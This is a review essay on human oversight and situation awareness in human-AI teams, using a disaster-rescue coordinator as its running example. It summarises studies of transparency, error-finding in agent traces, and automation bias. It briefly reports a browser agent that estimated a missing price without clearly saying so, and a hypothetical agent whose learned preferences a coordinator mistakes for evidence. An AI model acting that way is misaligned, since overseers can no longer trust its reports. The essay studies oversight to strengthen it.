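*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment in favour of the model. Participants commanded several kinds of unmanned vehicle (the "UxV" of the title) with help from an agent that recommended a preferred plan and a backup for every mission. All participants used three versions of the display: one with basic information about the plans, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also included uncertainty.

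According to the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its recommendations by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2 per cent, but correct rejections by another 14 per cent. Participants trusted the agent more when it was more transparent and did not report a higher workload.

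Mercado's participants became more sensitive to the difference between the agent's good and bad recommendations. If the display had only made the agent more persuasive, they should have accepted more of both. Showing the agent's uncertainty helped most with bad recommendations, which makes sense because a warning that a plan may fail is most useful when the plan is poor. However, the experiment examined performance, trust and workload, so we can only infer greater awareness from the better choices. The participants also had a backup plan ready whenever they rejected the preferred one, whereas the coordinator may have to make her own.

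*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found no such improvement. Participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. One group saw a more transparent version of the aid. Both groups could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. The payment scheme also made some decisions riskier than others.

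Transparency made no difference to accuracy or workload. But people with the more transparent aid checked it less and didn't spend the extra time on high-risk decisions that people spent with the less transparent one. The stakes had a clearer effect than transparency on how well people dealt with bad advice. In high-risk decisions, people were more likely to reject bad advice, checked the aid more often and reported a higher workload.

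Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, because people were just as accurate with less effort. That is reasonable for their task, since using the calculator was a waste if the display already contained what it would have shown. But people also check less when they have simply come to trust a display. Their steady accuracy suggests that this did little harm in the experiment, but it would be more dangerous with an agent whose rare errors did not show on the display.

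Other results lean towards Mercado's. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett, Loft and colleagues (2025) again studied people controlling unmanned vehicles. People used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see gave no advantage over a fixed setting, so designers cannot simply leave the choice to the user. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also found, across two experiments, that transparency could improve performance without adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty, as one would hope if people were taking the warnings seriously.

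The National Academies cite a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found significant support for using transparency to reduce out-of-the-loop problems. They also cite work by Selkowitz and colleagues in which situation awareness improved when the display added predictions. But the studies displayed very different information, and the National Academies conclude that nobody yet knows which information is most worth showing. Results also conflict on how displaying uncertainty affects workload. Kunze and colleagues found that it helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload.

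The case for transparency is therefore fairly good when an agent advises on a bounded task and people have the time and knowledge to weigh its reasons. It is a weaker answer to Bainbridge, because reading an agent's reasons is still less active than working out a plan. Most of these results also concern choices made with the agent's help, so they do not show that people could carry on without it.

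### Showing people afterwards what the robots did

If explanation builds mental models, reviewing a robot's behaviour after one mission should make people more aware in the next. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 66 people. Each participant supervised two simulated vehicles that drove themselves over rough ground. When a vehicle stopped and signalled for help, the participant had to drive it past the obstacle. Participants also had to correct vehicles that flagged the wrong objects, and to count items in photographs as a distraction.

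The experimenters asked SAGAT questions about both vehicles five times in each mission, for a maximum score of 30. Between the two missions, every participant reviewed parts of the first one. One group used the new interface, which replayed the mission with coloured outlines showing when a vehicle was driving itself, slowing down, waiting for help or under human control. Another group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only heard the experimenter describe what had happened.

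Average awareness rose from 22 points to 24, a borderline result (p = 0.05). It rose about as much with the spoken description (20 per cent) as with the new interface (19 per cent), and by 10 per cent with the recording. The differences between the three were not significant (p = 0.64).

Dallas and colleagues give more weight to the results from the 28 people who scored below average in the first mission. Their awareness rose by 72 per cent with the interface, 22 per cent with the recording and 42 per cent with the description. But the difference was not significant either (p = 0.10), and percentage gains look large when people start from a low score. The result is a good reason to run another experiment with people whose awareness is poor. The study also had no group that skipped the review, so practice alone could explain the improvement from one mission to the next.

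### Looking for errors in an agent's trace

A software agent that uses a web browser may visit many pages before it answers. Developers usually show this work as a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons, with screenshots of the pages it visited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

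In an initial observational study, participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser and lets its user edit the plan, follow the work live or take over. Each participant ran three errands at once. With the agent's help, they failed in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

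The trace might have contained all the necessary evidence, but people found it long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list. The list also took the longest to review. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

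People's written comments about their mistakes are perhaps more useful than the percentages. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible procedure is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step properly, and the flowchart emphasized the procedure and hid the details. One participant also complained that the evidence limited people to checking the path the agent had taken: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

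Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. To compare this interface with the ordinary trace, they had twelve new participants judge four answers with each, two right and two wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. The results follow, converted from percentages into numbers of judgements.

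| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent with the new interface, but only because people no longer doubted two right answers. They accepted exactly as many wrong answers as before. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful sign of error. That difference disappeared with the new interface, so someone who double-checked only the answers she felt unsure about would have caught fewer errors.

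How the researchers built the interface may partly explain this. They wrote its contents by hand from the agent's record, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. The list made the agent's account easier to read but could not correct it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, and its confidence result is imprecise. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Because participants reviewed finished work, the comparison tests explanation more than live transparency.

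### Telling information from persuasion

More information helps when it differs depending on whether the agent is right or wrong, and when the person knows enough to see the difference. For this coordinator, the statement that the agent has no report of survivors at the school meets both conditions. "The plan considers road access and crew availability" does not meet the first, because the agent could print it beside any plan. People in the trace studies asked for this kind of useful information, such as what the agent had looked for and not found, and which assumptions it had made.

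The National Academies cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely too much on an AI even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. One reason is that people judge a source by whether it sounds like an expert, not only by what it says. An agent that writes fluently about load-bearing walls can gain the coordinator's trust without having assessed the wall. The reasons an AI generates may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so even a careful reader can end up checking the wrong thing.

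Comparing a transparent agent with an opaque one cannot separate the two effects, because a transparent display brings both information and polish. A better experiment would give every group the same plans and add a placebo. One group would see only the plan. Another would see the agent's actual data, reasoning and uncertainty. The placebo group would see text of the same length, style and layout, made up of true statements that fit good and bad plans equally well. Suppose that 80 of 100 plans are good and the results come out like this (the figures are invented):

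| What the group sees | Good plans accepted, of 80 | Bad plans accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plan | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Placebo text | 72 | 15 | 77 |
| Actual reasoning and uncertainty | 68 | 5 | 83 |

The placebo increases the total number of correct decisions because it makes people accept more plans, good and bad, and most plans are good. Crews also go out on five more bad plans. An experimenter who counted only correct decisions would report that both displays had helped. Loft's and Mercado's experiments did vary whether the advice was right, but neither compared a real account with an empty one.

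To find out whether the informative display improves awareness as well as choices, the researchers would have to freeze the task and ask questions that the display doesn't answer, because any display makes people better at repeating what it contains. They could ask which crew would be cut off if the bridge closed, or what the plan had left out. Then they could switch the agent off without warning and let each group finish the search.

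## The case that awareness belongs to the whole team

When an experimenter freezes a rescue exercise and asks someone questions, the answers show what that one person knows. Suppose a neighbour has reported knocking under a school. The experimenter asks the coordinator where there may be survivors, and she mentions the knocking and gets full marks. The AI agent has also processed all its own data correctly. The school is still searched last, because nobody has passed the neighbour's report on to the agent. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that we should look for awareness in the whole team rather than in individual minds.

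*Is situation awareness all in the mind* compares where different disciplines locate situation awareness. Psychologists place it in people's heads and treat a team's awareness as the sum of its members'. Engineers place it in the displays and other objects that people use. Researchers in systems ergonomics, who study people and their equipment as one system, place it in the interaction between the two.

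### Knowledge spread over people and devices

Systems ergonomists call their theory distributed situation awareness. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is activated when a person or device is using it for the current task. Both people and devices can hold this knowledge, although for a device "knowledge" means only that it contains information relevant to the situation.

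Stanton and colleagues give the example of a firefighter who carries a handheld gas analyser into a building. The analyser measures the gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter reads the warning, realises that he is in danger and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees him pause, decides that the whole crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. She has not seen the reading, and the firefighter has told her nothing. Stanton and colleagues suggest that Endsley's three levels may be divided among the analyser and the two people, so that the analyser perceives, the firefighter understands and the commander projects.

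On this view, team members need compatible awareness: each needs a picture of the situation that is good enough for their own job and fits with the others', but the pictures don't have to be identical. Stanton and colleagues think that sharing all the separate views could confuse people, and that extra messages can delay action. They put more weight on knowing who is likely to have which information. The rescue coordinator doesn't have to know the gas level in every sector if she knows that the agent has it, but she does have to know that the agent cannot hear the radio.

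Stanton and colleagues tested their method at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training base with a simulated frigate operations room. During exercises with threats from aircraft, surface ships and submarines, an observer sat behind one of the officers, listened to the radio traffic and noted gestures and written messages. The researchers also interviewed people about their decisions and broke the mission down into seven tasks. They then drew a network of the 64 classes of information that the whole operation used, such as "range", "radar" and "intent". Twelve of these were linked to at least five others. Different tasks used different parts of the network. Identifying targets used five of those twelve classes, while engaging targets used ten. Most of the information the crew shared went through two officers.

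Unlike a test of one person's memory, a map like this can show a designer which officer would become a bottleneck. But the study did not compare successful missions with failed ones, so it doesn't show that better distributed awareness leads to better results. Stanton and colleagues also claim that the links in a network matter more than its nodes. They derive this from the assumption that teams perform best when distributed awareness is good throughout, and they say they still need evidence for the theory.

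In the doctoral thesis *Distributed Situation Awareness*, Sorensen found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good performance and had a moderate negative correlation with poor performance. How the team was organised appeared to influence this relationship. More effective teams communicated a great deal and shared information in a different pattern from less effective ones. This is encouraging, but a correlation cannot show whether communication made the teams effective or whether teams in control of their task had more time to talk.

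For the school, the theory gives much the same diagnosis as Endsley's. Endsley would say that the agent lacks something it needs for its job, and Stanton would say that the fact never got from the coordinator to the agent. *State-of-Science*, a later review of individual, team and system models, recommends choosing the model that suits the problem. That advice is sensible when the diagnoses agree.

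A team as a whole can have knowledge that one member lacks, which matters when that member has to take over. One principle of distributed awareness is that one agent may compensate when another's awareness gets worse. Suppose the rescue agent keeps track of every crew's way out and the coordinator no longer does. An analyst who maps only the system may find nothing wrong, because the system still contains the knowledge. If the agent then crashes, that knowledge is lost, and the coordinator has to take over without it, like Bainbridge's control-room operator. Anyone who uses the distributed approach for a human-AI team should therefore ask who would still have each important piece of information if one member dropped out.

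### Awareness as communication

Nancy Cooke and colleagues went further in 2013 with a theory called interactive team cognition. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) summarises the theory, which holds that a team's thinking can be observed in the communication among its members. Researchers can therefore study it by analysing what members say to each other, without having to reconstruct it from what each member remembers. Related work by Gorman and colleagues emphasises timing and coordination, because the right member has to receive the information at the right time and place.

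A researcher could apply this to the rescue team by closing a bridge in the middle of an exercise. She would record who noticed first, who told whom, what they left out and how long it took before crew 3 had a new route. In one team, everybody might be able to answer questions about the bridge, but only after ten minutes of each member assuming that somebody else had warned the crew. In another, the agent might tell the crew leader within seconds and never tell the coordinator. The second team responded to the closure better, although it would score lower on a freeze test of the coordinator.

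The number of messages is a poor measure on its own, because confused people may talk more. An AI may also miss unspoken signals that people understand. The commander at the fire understood a pause in a doorway because she knew how firefighters behave, but a software agent can use that signal only if a camera records it and the software interprets it correctly. People also notice when a colleague goes unusually quiet, but an agent that sends no message may have nothing to report, may have lost its connection or may have failed to recognise a problem. The coordinator cannot tell which unless the agent is designed to report regularly.

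Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, try to combine the individual and team views. Their framework has one cycle for the person and one for the AI. Each member acts on its model of the situation and updates that model in response to what it then finds. A third cycle represents the team, which has a common understanding, divides up the work and acts on the same world. Members contribute to the team cycle through what Gao and colleagues call the transactive part, the knowledge and actions that pass between an individual and the team.

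The framework treats the AI as a team member that has its own view of the situation but differs from human members. Engineers can change its model and its abilities after deployment. The AI can also give every item of information equal priority, whereas people can attend to only a few at once. So the coordinator may have heard about the knocking but not have it in mind when the agent presents its plan. Gao and colleagues insist that people keep the final decision.

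This is a useful list of things to examine, but it is not yet a falsifiable theory. Gao and colleagues write that performance will not suffer as long as the team's understanding and control remain good, whatever happens to the process. Testing that claim would require measuring understanding and control separately from performance, and the framework includes no experiment that does so. Gao and colleagues do cite work by McNeese, Demir and others that pointed to adverse effects on awareness in human-AI teams, so they don't assume that adding an AI member helps.

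### Does "lost situation awareness" explain a failure?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made an older criticism that applies to every version of the concept. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they argue that complacency, their main example, and situation awareness are folk models, meaning common-sense explanations that sound scientific. They say such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things researchers can measure. They also say that folk models resist being proved wrong and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

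Suppose the coordinator sends a crew under the leaning wall, and an investigator writes that she had lost situation awareness. If his only evidence is that she sent the crew there, his finding restates the accident without explaining it. Dekker later criticised reports of an American jet crew who had supposedly lost awareness when they bombed the wrong village. He wrote that such a finding is "merely the difference between what we know now, versus what the pilot knew then". It also makes it easy to blame the pilot and stop investigating.

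Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics' objections rest on misreadings of her model. One misreading is that people must pass through the three levels in strict order. Gao and colleagues note that she describes people as generally moving up the levels, but not linearly, because what they expect to happen also directs what they look at.

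Endsley's best defence against the charge of circularity is that SAGAT measures awareness before anyone knows how the mission will end. Awareness can then turn out to be good when performance is bad, or the reverse, so the idea can be proved wrong. The fighter pilots' awareness, for example, improved while their missions still fell short. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge is stronger against accident reports, and against any study that infers poor awareness from the mistake it is supposed to explain. It partly applies to the 2014 meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect, which counted some mistakes as signs of low awareness.

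*Broken components versus broken systems*, a 2015 reply to Dekker from supporters of distributed awareness, agrees with him that it is wrong to treat a person as a broken component, and concludes that systems lose awareness, not people. This spreads the blame more fairly but doesn't solve the problem of hindsight, because after any accident an investigator can find a message that somebody should have sent. Stanton and colleagues themselves said that their knowledge network was probably best drawn up after the event. To avoid relying on hindsight, researchers would have to specify beforehand which information must reach which team member, and by when, and then count how often it did.

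### Can an AI share awareness at all?

The National Academies expect people and AI systems to understand the same situation differently, because they have different sensors and interpret information in different ways. They think better displays, communication and training can reduce this problem. Humr and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that autonomous systems cannot truly share awareness with people, at least in the near future, because they lack three things that sharing it requires. They reach this conclusion using situations theory, an account of how people form a perspective on a problem, but readers can judge the three reasons without it.

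The first is requisite variety, a principle from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. To control a system, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on cannot deal with a heatwave. Humr and colleagues argue that a machine has a limited set of sensors and actions, so it cannot match the variety of a complex environment. Its filters may also remove important information from the picture that everybody uses, and people may not know what the machine can detect.

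The limit on inputs and actions is much looser than it was for a drone with two sensors. An AI agent in 2026 may take in text, photographs and speech, write programs and use other software. It still cannot respond to a radio message it never receives, but in the rescue case somebody could connect the radio. Ashby's principle also applies to people. The coordinator cannot smell gas from her tent or look at 200 drone images at once. If a limited view of the environment ruled out shared awareness, two people in different places could not have it either. The principle concerns the controller as a whole, and a member with different senses may increase the team's variety. A practical worry remains, because people often do not know what an agent has taken into account.

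Humr and colleagues' second reason is counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened, or would happen, if something were different. They use Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is seeing which things occur together, the next is predicting the effect of an action, and the top is imagining how things would have gone otherwise. Humr and colleagues wrote that computers were largely limited to the lowest rung. In one of their examples, a drone always took off from the same spot and gradually wore hollows in the runway, until one day the programmed thrust could not get it moving.

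That drone followed a fixed routine, so it is weak evidence about systems that plan. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe agents that can simulate several possible next steps and revise their plans as they go. Language models now also readily answer counterfactual ("what if") questions, but a fluent answer may repeat a familiar pattern and fail in an unfamiliar case. A researcher could ask the rescue agent which crew would be cut off if the bridge closed, then close the bridge in a simulation and check the answer. Asking many such questions, including some about unusual towns, would show how far to trust the agent.

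Humr and colleagues also say that two agents who share a causal model will give the same counterfactual judgements. A good test of sharing is therefore to ask the coordinator and the agent the same counterfactual questions separately. If the coordinator says that closing the bridge would trap crew 3 and the agent says it would make no difference, they do not share an understanding of the plan, even if both approve of it.

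The last reason concerns harm. Humr and colleagues borrow the term "algedonic feedback" from Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management. It refers to signals of pain or pleasure that push a system back towards its goals. For example, a soldier under fire feels fear until the threat has gone. An autonomous machine faces no such risk of harm and no punishment for a bad choice, so they conclude that it cannot truly share the soldier's awareness.

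Developers already train AI systems with rewards and penalties, and they could make the rescue agent stop its plan whenever a crew leader reports an injury. The agent would then receive feedback about harm, though it would still have nothing to lose. But the coordinator is not under the leaning wall either, and if sharing awareness required facing the same danger, she could not share it with her own crews. Humr and colleagues define shared awareness as including equal risks, alongside equal comprehension and goals, so their definition excludes any agent with nothing at stake. Their argument about responsibility is better, since people may reasonably hesitate to let something that has nothing to lose decide who enters a building.

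None of the three reasons rules out a person and an AI sharing awareness in the modest sense of having the same information about the things both need to know. Distributed awareness requires even less. The firefighter's gas analyser can respond in only a few ways, doesn't consider counterfactuals and feels no fear, but the crew still gets out because of it.

### How repeated updating could widen a gap

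Talking might help teammates who start with different pictures of a situation to form a shared one. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025), Bowen Lou and three co-authors wrote that continuous feedback loops keep shared awareness responsive to changing circumstances. In their commentary on agents a year later, they asked whether the loops could do the opposite. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty.

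Trajectory uncertainty concerns what the agent will do during a task. When the coordinator approves the morning's plan, she cannot know every step the agent will take, because it may reorder the steps when a road closes or pass part of the job to other software. Epistemic uncertainty concerns what the agent produces. It may describe a wall convincingly on poor evidence, and some of its outputs, such as a plan that favours one neighbourhood over another, cannot be checked against a single correct answer. Regime uncertainty concerns whether the rules behind the agent's behaviour will change from one task to the next, which may happen because of a new version, different instructions, extra tools or its accumulated memory of the user.

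These uncertainties can make it harder for the coordinator to correct an agent. The agent may revise its plan faster than she can follow. Its early steps may also limit later ones. If it sends the only crane east in the morning, her objection in the afternoon may come too late. And if the agent's objectives have changed since yesterday, her earlier corrections may no longer fit.

Lou and colleagues also describe a loop in which the agent learns from human responses that its own earlier outputs have shaped. For example, the agent ranks large buildings first, and the coordinator approves because the largest building that day is a full hospital. The agent records a preference for large buildings and ranks them higher the next day. She assumes that it has new information about where people are trapped, so she approves again. Each has learned only from the other, not about the town, and she now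 mistakes the agent's guess about her preferences for evidence about where survivors are.

Lou and colleagues make a conceptual argument and collected no data. The findings they cite on how early AI output anchors people's judgement come largely from research on algorithmic advice. Members of human teams can also convince one another of a mistaken view. Lou and colleagues think common norms and accountability restrain people in a way they do not restrain agents, but their commentary does not show how large the difference is. Organisations can reduce some of the uncertainty, for example by keeping the same version of an agent throughout an operation and limiting what it remembers.

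The most useful proposal from Lou and colleagues is to measure what they call projection congruence, the degree to which a person and an AI expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. They recommend comparing the full range of futures each considers possible, not just the most likely one. They also want researchers to repeat the measurement over time to see whether agreement settles, drifts or swings back and forth.

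In a rescue exercise, a researcher could stop the work after every round and ask the coordinator and the agent separately how likely each crew is to finish before dark. Suppose that 65 per cent of crews finish, and that at first the coordinator's forecasts average 60 per cent and the agent's average 80. If the averages move to 50 and 90 after five rounds, updating has doubled the gap. If they move to 84 and 86, the two nearly agree but both are about 20 points too high, so the researcher has to compare the forecasts with events as well as with each other. The researcher would also ask both how many hours of delay they would accept to spare a crew a given danger, because two planners with identical forecasts may still weigh delay against danger differently.

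To test whether the agent's adaptation causes the drift, she could give some teams an agent that learns from their responses and others an identical agent with its learning switched off. A third group with a human planner would show how much drift is normal between people. The agent's stated forecast may not match the expectations behind its plan, but she can compare the forecast with the agent's actions. If the agent predicts that crew 3 will be out before dark but reserves floodlights for the crew until midnight, she should not take the prediction at face value.

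## Whether people decide better with an AI's advice or plan

Whether people decide better with an AI is a separate question from whether they stay aware, and the answer depends on whether the team is compared with the person alone or the AI alone. Suppose the rescue coordinator alone judges 70 of 100 sectors correctly, her agent alone judges 80 correctly, and together they judge 78 correctly. The agent has helped her, but the crews would have been better off if she had not changed its labels.

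Researchers call it human augmentation when a person working with an AI does better than the person alone. They call it synergy only when the combination also does better than the AI alone. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "helps" is between people who are making different comparisons.

Researchers also disagree about what an AI should give people. If it only describes the situation, the person still has to weigh the options. If it recommends an option, she can accept or reject it. If it proposes a plan, accepting it means accepting a series of choices at once.

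### Better than people, but worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared these using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. A g of +0.5 means that the first group did better by half a standard deviation.

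People with an AI did better than people alone (+0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the better of the two alone (+0.19), but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

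The result depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is worse than if they had always followed its advice. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

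*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with an AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). There had been some reason to expect this loss to disappear, because the earlier studies mostly tested older systems and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The margins of error of the old and new losses overlap, so the new result isn't evidence that teams are getting worse.

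The −0.35 is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, include a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular team. The comparison is also a little unfair to the team, because a rescue service has to guess beforehand whether the human or the AI will do better, which an experimenter learns only afterwards.

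The newer analysis suggests another explanation for why people lose more on decision tasks than on creation tasks. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. The greater losses may therefore come from people overruling a stronger adviser, rather than from deciding being unsuited to teamwork.

In most of the older decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the same decision again. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work into different subtasks did better on both comparisons. This association is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not claim that dividing the work caused the improvement, though it plausibly could. If an agent reads drone images while the coordinator works the radio, the team has two sources of information. If both judge the same photographs, the coordinator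 mostly adds a second opinion that is worse than the agent's.

### Good overrides, bad overrides and automation bias

The coordinator's 78 correct sectors could come about like this (the figures are invented):

| Who would be right alone | Sectors | What she does | Correct together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the agent | 20 | follows the agent in 12, overrides it in 8 | 12 |
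| Only the coordinator | 10 | follows the agent in 4, overrides it in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | keeps the shared answer | 0 |

She makes six good overrides and eight bad ones, so the team gets 78 right, two fewer than the agent's 80. If she made only four bad ones, the team would get 82 right and beat both members. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions of this kind. Synergy depends on whether the person and the AI correct each other's errors, so two highly accurate members can't produce any if they fail on the same cases.

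In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are. The coordinator would then make neither her six good overrides nor her eight bad ones. The team would perform only as well as the agent alone, so asking her would not improve its decisions.

The four sectors where she was right and gave way are examples of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission). In an error of omission, for example, nobody checks the school's cellar for gas because the agent has raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found both kinds of error in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, their review of experiments with imperfect decision aids.

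A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI might have made that mistake alone, so the match doesn't always indicate bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, therefore counts the cases in which a person's first judgement was right but she changed it after seeing wrong output from the AI. This better separates bias from mistakes people would have made anyway, but it covers only errors of commission, because in an error of omission the person doesn't change her mind.

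A very reliable machine seems to make the bias worse. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. It is unclear how much expertise protects people. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. But *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites research in which less experienced doctors changed their diagnoses more readily when software disagreed with them. Perhaps experts are less easily swayed when a machine disagrees with them, but no better at noticing when they should check its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether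 people are accountable for the outcome.

### When the AI hands over a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan, its actions, both or neither. The researchers gave 248 people six simulated everyday errands, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, wrote a plan with numbered steps and then turned each step into one action. People involved in the planning could add, delete, split and rewrite steps. Those involved in the execution could approve, comment on or replace each action.

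Three of the errands show why the averages hardly moved. The figures are the percentages of errands that ended correctly.

| Errand | Person changes nothing | Only the actions | Only the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Changing an alarm (good plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| A trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
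| Average of all six | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The plan for the currency task put both exchanges into one step, so the agent made only one. People who could edit the plan could split the step, but roughly nine in ten still got a wrong result. The plan for the alarm was already perfect, and people made it worse. For the trip, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not meet the request, and some people caught this when they could inspect the choice. None of the differences between the four averages was significant.

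Working on a plan did not make people better at judging whether to trust it, contrary to what He and colleagues had expected. Most people in every group trusted the flawed plans, which were tidy and covered most of what the errand required. Taking part in the planning also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

This is poor evidence of how often current agents fail but better evidence of how people check plans, because a newer agent will presumably write a flawed plan at least as fluently. People found it easier to correct an action they could compare with the request than to predict that a step would go wrong. Approving a plan at the start may therefore be a weak safeguard on its own. The coordinator might do more good by checking again just before the agent sends the only crane east.

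In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) had thirteen people move through a simulated building full of locked doors, fires and victims whose health declined with every step. Participants could see only nearby cells and did not see the victims' health. Each person played one round alone and two with a language model, which they could ask for directions, such as which victim to go to next. One version of the model answered in one sentence and the other in three or four.

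With the model, people rescued more victims per step and scored more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. Points could rise without more rescues because people lost points for picking up decoys or the dead. An eye tracker showed that people looked less at the building and more at the chat window. The shift away from the building was smaller among people classed as experts, who also scanned more actively when the model was available. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a "verification loop", in which experts keep checking the advice against the scene.

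That interpretation goes further than the data. The "experts" had no special experience of rescue work; they were the participants who had scored higher on two short tests of tracking and finding objects on a screen. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether looking at the building more would have stopped anyone from following a bad instruction. There were only thirteen participants, so even the difference in where they looked needs to be replicated.

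The experiment also can't show whether people benefited from the advice or from the information. Each request gave directions and also revealed the victims' health for five seconds. People might have done just as well with the health readings alone. Most research on AI advice has the same problem, since a recommendation usually tells people something about the situation that they didn't know.

### When the AI always has an answer

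People can often also decline to decide. The coordinator, for example, can hold a crew back and send another drone. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered.

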